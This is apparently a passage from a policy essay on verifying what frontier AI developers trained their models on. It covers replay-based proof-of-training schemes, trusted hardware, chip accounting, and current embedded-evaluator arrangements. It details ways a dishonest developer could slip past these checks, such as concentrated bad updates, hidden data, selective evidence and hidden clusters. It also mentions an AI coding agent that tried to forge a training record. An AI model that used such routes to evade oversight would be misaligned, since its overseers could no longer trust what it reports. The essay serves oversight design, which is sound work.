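A related test puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. For each text, the verifier measures how much memorisation rose over the stretch, and finds the level that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If the developer skipped half of the declared data, that half would behave like unseen text, so at least 5% of the whole stretch would fall below that level. If the verifier finds only 1% below it, the developer skipped at most about a tenth. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit was close to the true fraction for honest stretches, and the test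 could distinguish them from stretches with even small amounts of data missing.

The scheme is much weaker against data that the developer added. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one stretch, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, because a verifier can't test texts that it doesn't know about. The weights did move noticeably further in that stretch, and they also moved further when the extra data was only 5% but consisted of code from GitHub instead of web pages. A verifier could replay such a stretch to check. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection, and that a temporarily lower learning rate might hide a larger one. The scheme is therefore fairly good at testing a developer's claim that it used certain safety data, but poor at testing a claim that it left out exploits.

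In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) slightly modified a known attack and used it to defeat a recent scheme that relied only on statistics of the checkpoints. To end the cycle of new checks and new forgeries, they then looked for a criterion that would apply to a whole class of forgeries.

Chang and colleagues judge a training record by the data that can be reconstructed from it. The verifier takes a stretch of checkpoints from the record and constructs synthetic data that would move the weights from the first to the last. It then trains new models on the synthetic data and tests them on real examples of the same task. Chang and colleagues argue that data constructed from a forged record will either fail to reproduce the change in weights or not resemble real data. If two parties claim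 the same model, the verifier believes the one whose record leads to the more accurate models. Neither party has to reveal its training data.

This is a sensible way to tell an owner from a thief, but it seems much less useful for checking what else an owner trained on. A developer that trained on ordinary code and a few exploits has real checkpoints from a real run, and the synthetic data would probably be good enough to pass.

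### Recording every update

If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a verifier may have to replay up to 1,000 steps to test one, and saving the weights at every step takes an enormous amount of storage. Witnesses, a system Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, instead records a small sketch of the weights at every update.

The system runs beside the training program on the developer's computers. It records fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data before each update, and of the weights and optimizer state after it. It then derives a random-looking number from these fingerprints and the record so far. If the number falls below a chosen limit, the system reruns the update with the declared program and compares the results. The developer can't tell whether the system will check an update until after committing to the outcome.

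Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a single-use key. If someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the hash in the next one.

To make the sketch, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns. Suppose a row has three weights and Q has a single column with three equal entries, so the sketch is proportional to the sum of the weights. Changing only one weight changes the sum, so keeping the sum the same requires changing at least two, such as raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1. In general, if Q has l columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. To link a finished model to the run, a verifier can also compute the model's sketch and look for it in the record.

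The data fingerprints let a verifier check whether specific text was absent from the declared data. The system hashes every sequence of a fixed number of tokens in the data. A verifier with a copy of an exploit can hash it the same way and search the record for a match. If the record is valid and the exploit is at least as long as one of these sequences, finding no match means that the declared data did not contain it. No method that uses only the weights can establish this. However, the check works only for exact text. If a developer renamed the variables throughout an exploit, the hashes would be different.

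Liu and Sharma trained a model with 2.02 billion weights on two processors and checked 1% of the updates. With their system, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run for a model of that size. Nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low on thousands of chips.

They also tested the system on runs with undeclared additions, removals or substitutions that they had spread evenly through the data. It caught these changes about as often as the theory predicts, and almost always when there were enough of them to poison a model, according to earlier studies. A developer that concentrated its undeclared training in one or two updates would be much more likely to escape detection.

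Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee than the sampling formula, which assumes that replaying a bad update always exposes it. When the system replays an update, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose Q has 40 columns and a cheat alters 41 of 2 billion weights without changing the sketch or the optimizer state. The system then has about a one in 5 billion chance per update of catching the change, because it has to pick that update to replay and then pick one of those 41 weights.

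Such a cheat would take careful design and may not achieve much. Liu and Sharma tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responded to chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same, but they could detect every altered model they reported from its sketch. Ordinary training on exploits would also change the sketch, so the simple formula is probably a reasonable guide to that threat.

### What Witnesses takes on trust

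The replays happen on the developer's machines during training, so the verifier has to trust the program that runs them. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and hide its secret keys inside it. They assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code, or change it without spoiling the record. These are strong assumptions about a program running on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma don't claim the protection is completely secure, and they say they haven't done a full professional audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a false record in eight hours, but a developer with a valuable secret could spend months trying.

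Liu and Sharma use disguised code because it is faster. Their formal argument allows for replacing it with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which would remove the need to trust disguised code.

The verifier must also allow only one attempt at each registered run and treat an abandoned attempt as a failure. A run with 300 bad updates passes about one time in 20 when the system checks 1% of updates, so a developer that could restart at will might keep trying until one passed.

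Another assumption is that the training program itself contains no undeclared data. If a developer hid data there instead of in the batches, every replay would use it too. The system therefore measures the size of the compiled program, which limits how much data it could hold. Finally, the verifier needs the complete starting weights and optimizer state.

### When honest replays disagree

Witnesses replays each update on the same hardware that performed it, which avoids rounding differences between processors. Liu and Sharma got identical results on the same hardware with and without their system. An independent verifier usually has different processors, so even an honest replay will not match exactly.

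One solution is to allow for some error. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recorded and replayed checkpoints by the average distance the two moved from the start of the stretch. If each moved 10 units and they ended up 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts errors below a limit it has set by repeating honest training.

Small differences tend to build up over a long stretch, so the limit has to be looser, and a dishonest developer can use the extra room. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a developer can do within that limit. In the setting they studied, a customer pays another company to fine-tune an open model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and replay rules. After the company trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, a random draw decides which stretches a committee will replay.

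OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. The committee computes the gradient at the replayed checkpoint and at the company's checkpoint on the same batch. It then compares the whole distribution of differences with a limit, because a large difference in a few places could disappear in an average. Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten kinds of processor and set the limit at three times the differences they found.

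In the hardest test, they made a small change to the updates to make the model choose particular wrong answers. The verifier limited either the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, or the difference between gradients, and they made the change as large as each limit allowed. With no limit, the attack succeeded for 86 of 100 targets on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The table shows how often it succeeded under each limit.

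| Steps in each replayed stretch | Limit on weights, Qwen3-4B | Limit on weights, ResNet image classifier | Limit on gradients, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The gradient check also caught simpler cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using lower precision than declared. It rarely rejected honest work. Before the threefold allowance, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps under the conditions used to set the limit. With the allowance, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches when Su and colleagues changed the dataset. But these results apply only to the stretches the committee opens, and Su and colleagues did not study attacks on the optimizer state.

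One estimate covers a run of a million steps that adjusts 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. If the run is divided into stretches of 2,000 steps, checking 5% of the stretches would add 14.3% to the computing. Saving only the ends of the stretches would cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to about 46 gibibytes.

If the company cheats in just one stretch, there is still only a 5% chance that the committee will open it. To make up for this, OVIG requires the company to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails the check. In OVIG's example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. That may work for a cheap fine-tuning job, but it's hard to see what deposit would deter a government, or a developer that expected a hidden capability to be worth billions.

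Another way to deal with different processors is to record how the numbers were rounded. Suppose the developer's processor calculates 0.12449 and the verifier's calculates 0.12451. Rounded to three decimal places, these become 0.124 and 0.125. If the developer records that it rounded down, the verifier can do the same, which can make the two calculations match exactly. However, the developer has to record rounding decisions throughout the model, even when it trains only a small part. Su and colleagues estimate that for their example, this would take 4.75 times as much extra computing as OVIG and about 1,149 times as much storage.

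### Cryptographic proofs and trusted chips

A verifier could avoid sampling if the developer proved that every step was correct. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible in principle. They let a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The verifier doesn't need to trust the developer's hardware, and it can't miss a bad step by choosing other steps to replay.

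The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving all 928,646 training steps of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model would take about 20 years, before allowing for larger batches. More machines could shorten this, and better methods may reduce the total computation. Peigné and colleagues argued in 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but their proposal involves dedicated hardware.

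Trusted hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A verifier that trusts the processor doesn't need to repeat the work. Su and colleagues warn that this trust depends on the chip's isolation and on preventing information leaks, and that researchers have found weaknesses in both. Shavit says that a developer with unlimited physical access to the chip could undermine these protections. He suggests that inspectors look for signs of tampering afterwards, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

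| Method | Scale of the reported result | Reported cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Attacks tested on 124 million weights | 1.3% of training, plus any replays | Statistical tests with no proof of security |
| Witnesses | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The sealed program on the developer's machines |
| OVIG | 24.9 million trained weights in a 4-billion-weight model | 14.3% more computing when checking 5% of stretches | The error limit and most of the committee |
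| Zero-knowledge proofs | 10 million weights | Just under a second per update | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Trusted hardware | No test in these studies | Low, but without a figure | The chip and its maker |

The overheads in the table aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models, batch sizes and replay rates. Even so, the methods with the strongest guarantees are the furthest from working at the scale of a frontier model, and the methods with lower overhead require the verifier to trust either a sample or a machine.

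### What a valid record leaves open

Even a perfect record covers only the run it describes. Liu and Sharma make no claim about how the developer obtained the starting weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning. If the run began from random weights, the verifier can recompute them from the seed. If it began from an earlier model, the developer could have trained that model on the exploits without keeping a record, which is the same trick that defeats subtraction. To rule this out, the verifier would need valid records for the earlier model and every model before it, back to random weights.

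Shavit notes that publishing records of some training runs wouldn't prove that a company had not trained other models. The records also wouldn't show whether the company had discarded other runs before choosing which one to release.

In reinforcement learning, a record of the updates could include every answer and its score. But it wouldn't show whether the grader had seen the model's chain of thought unless the record also covered how the developer produced the scores.

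The verifier also has to decide whether the declared data were safe. A developer could honestly declare number sequences that can pass a teacher model's preference for cats to a model trained on them. The hashes would match and every replay would succeed, but a search of the data for references to cats would find none.

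## What access would the verifier of a frontier model need, and what is on offer now?

Replay requires the developer's data, code and checkpoints, and researchers have so far tried it only on models far smaller than the leading ones. Liu and Sharma's largest test of Witnesses used a model with 2.02 billion weights. Audits that need only the weights have been tried on somewhat larger models. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on public models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data. Developers now disclose very little of this, so outsiders can't tell how much larger the leading models are than the ones tested.

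### What is different about frontier training?

The main obstacle to giving a verifier the checkpoints is probably that anyone who gets a copy of the last one has the developer's product. The size of the files is a smaller obstacle. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer saves each in 16 bits. One checkpoint then takes up 2 terabytes, and Adam's two running averages add another 8 if the developer keeps them in 32 bits. Twenty checkpoints with their optimizer states come to 200 terabytes. Sending them would be awkward but possible, taking about two days at 10 gigabits per second.

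Long reinforcement learning runs are also harder to replay. The model may spend hours on a task, running programs and reading websites, and what it learns depends on the results it gets back. By the time a verifier repeats the task, a website may have changed. The developer can save a log of every attempt, and the verifier can repeat the weight update from that log. The verifier can also calculate how probable each logged answer was under the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it, which would expose crudely faked answers. But it can't check that a website returned the text in the log.

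Some released models don't come directly from a training step at all. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights:

θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B

If a developer merges two models, A and B, by averaging their weights, no replay from a checkpoint of either one will arrive at the merged weights θ, even if the developer is honest. If A and B started from the same weights, the displacement of the merged model is ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B, so any training on exploits in A changes the merged weights by only half as much as it changed A's. The verifier needs to know how the developer merged the models and needs a training record for each of them. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, creates a similar problem, because a complete record of the student's training contains the teacher's answers but not the data that the teacher trained on.

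No developer has published a frontier run the way the developers of Pythia and OLMo published theirs, so an outside verifier has no frontier run to calibrate its tests on. An evaluator working inside a company could use the company's earlier runs, but it would depend on the company's account of those runs.

### Are the declared runs all the runs?

Even a perfect record of one run doesn't show whether there were others. Baker and colleagues propose checking for other runs by accounting for chips, because large collections of chips are relatively easy to track. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data take up very little space.

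Under their scheme, companies would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they used them for. The verifier would then have to establish four things:

- The declared training and use of models happened as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared clusters big enough for a violation.

A verifier could check the third point by comparing two totals. Sensors such as power meters would help it estimate how much computing a cluster did, and it would use separate, physically secured chips to check how much the declared work required. For a rough idea of the first total, take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice chips fall well short of their peak, so suppose they average 40% of it over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

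10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the declared runs account for only 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the missing operations would be enough to train GPT-3 nearly ten times. But if the chips really averaged 36% of their peak, nothing is missing. A fairly small error in the verifier's estimate of this percentage can therefore hide a substantial run or make an honest developer look guilty. Baker and colleagues list estimating the percentage and the corresponding power use among the unsolved research problems.

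The method also can't find short runs. Training a trillion-weight model on 1,000 exploits of 500 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. One chip at 40% of its peak could do that in about two hours, if we ignore the problem of fitting the model on it. The whole cluster supplies 21.6 million chip-hours over the 90 days. Baker and colleagues don't claim to catch such short runs, because they restrict their proposal to uses of thousands of chips for several months.

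To find undeclared clusters, a verifier needs to look beyond the sites it knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, interviews with staff, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and national intelligence. Governments could start on all of these except inspections fairly soon. Without much more research, the measures that rely on chips and sensors could probably be circumvented.

A developer that wants to cheat will also choose the easiest way to do it. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the developer will use a hidden cluster and face a 20% chance of being caught. Better weight analysis wouldn't raise that chance, because a hidden run doesn't change the declared model.

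### What do outside evaluators get now?

No current arrangement gives outsiders anything like this access, but several offer more than a finished model. Most of those date from the autumn of 2026. The table shows what their published terms cover.

| Arrangement | Finished model | Checkpoints | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Not specified | How Anthropic trained its models, but not their architecture |
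| OpenAI's pilot | Yes | Selected ones | Selected data, code and records of training interventions |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Regulators can request access | Not specified | A written description of the data, methods and computing |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, partly so that they could assess training processes as well as finished models. Days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would supply the first team. The announcement said that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, but that there were no standards yet for what they should see.

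In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need information about how it trained its models. Neither report lists the files METR can open, so it's unclear whether METR could get a full sequence of checkpoints.

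Excluding the architecture would be a problem for replay, because the program that turns one checkpoint into the next has to include it. METR could at most run that program without seeing how it works. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the risk at stake justifies it.

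OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offers assessors resources including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, which make up most of a training record. However, assessors get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what OpenAI and the assessors agree each project needs.

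Apollo's part of the pilot is the most relevant to claims about training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will study whether training gave models an incentive to subvert the safeguards around them. For this they will have access to selected training checkpoints, the relevant data and records of OpenAI's interventions in training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire will analyse models during training.

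Critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he approves of the four organisations and thinks their investigations will be valuable. But OpenAI's list names checkpoints and training data, which is encouraging for the narrower purpose of checking training claims.

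The White House accord is much vaguer. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor will assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls should cover models during both training and deployment. But the commitment doesn't mention outputs, weights, checkpoints or training records. A company could probably meet it by letting an auditor test its monitoring software. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

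The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe how they trained each model, where the data came from, how they selected it and how much computing they used. Regulators can request this description. It would give a verifier claims to check, but it is the developer's own account and doesn't have to include the checkpoints needed to replay the training run. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice also expects developers of models with "systemic risks" to let external evaluators test those models free of charge. Such testing doesn't include access to a model's training history.

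In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The records developers must keep during a run may matter more than how often auditors visit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, is more modest. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to send the government summaries of the risks from using their models internally and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

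### Grading audits

Because auditors can have so many kinds of access, the public learns very little from the word "audit" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of limited duration. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The proposal appeared alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

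The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* says that Level 1 roughly matched the situation in January 2026, when outsiders ran limited tests with restricted access. It describes Level 4 as "treaty-grade", meaning good enough for agreements between states. The new embedded teams go deeper than the January tests, but they fall far short of Level 4 because they still rely on the developer's cooperation.

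These assurance levels apply to a whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, so they don't correspond exactly to the kinds of evidence a verifier might hold. An auditor could learn a great deal about a company's security and decision-making and still be unable to say whether a particular file was in the training data. An audit report would be more useful if it gave the assurance level and listed what the auditor had examined, with separate entries for checkpoints chosen by the auditor and checkpoints chosen by the developer.

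### Who decides what the verifier sees?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Baker and colleagues point out that a full declaration of how a company used its chips would contain its model weights and algorithms, which are its most valuable property. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that information about training and computing is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies also worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. Companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

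A verifier often needs evidence that the developer wants to keep secret. For example, checking a claim about training data requires a list of that data, which can also help a competitor build a better model. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

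Redactions of this kind require readers to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders trust an accountant who has seen the books. METR had seen the redacted evidence and could say how far its conclusions depended on it. This is reasonable if the evaluator is competent and independent.

The problem is more serious if the developer chooses what the verifier sees. Suppose a run is divided into 100 stretches, one of which contains the exploits, and the verifier examines 20 of them thoroughly. A random selection has a 20% chance of including the bad stretch, but a dishonest developer making the selection would leave it out. Hand-picked evidence is therefore particularly poor support for a claim that something was absent.

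OpenAI's pilot allows some selection of this kind. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose the employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

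Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because developers choose who evaluates them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledges that it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies because they let it work with unreleased models and use their products for free, though it takes no other payment from them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its products. NPR also found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

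More than 100 researchers said in a public letter, reported in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### Inspection on the developer's premises

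As a compromise, the verifier could work on the developer's premises. It would choose which parts of the run to examine, test them there, and leave with only the results, while the checkpoints and data stayed on site. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI already work on site, but neither company has promised to let them choose freely what to examine.

Even with on-site access, an evaluator may not have time to review all the material. When OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The record of a frontier training run would be far larger.

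The verifier also has to trust the computer that runs its tests. A developer who controls that computer could in principle substitute a different checkpoint or make a failed replay look successful. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster whose security both sides have checked, and which could take in a lot of data but release little more than a verdict. An alternative is Confidential Computing, a kind of trusted hardware that can also hide each side's data from the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing, but Baker and colleagues warn that attackers could probably break current versions.

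On-site evaluators who arrive after a run has finished can only examine what the developer kept. For future runs, they could ask the developer for a hash of each checkpoint and data file as soon as it is created. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes of 20 checkpoints would take up 640 bytes, compared with 200 terabytes for the checkpoints and optimizer states. The hashes would also reveal nothing useful to a competitor, so this is one of the few requests that a developer could not reasonably refuse on trade-secret grounds.
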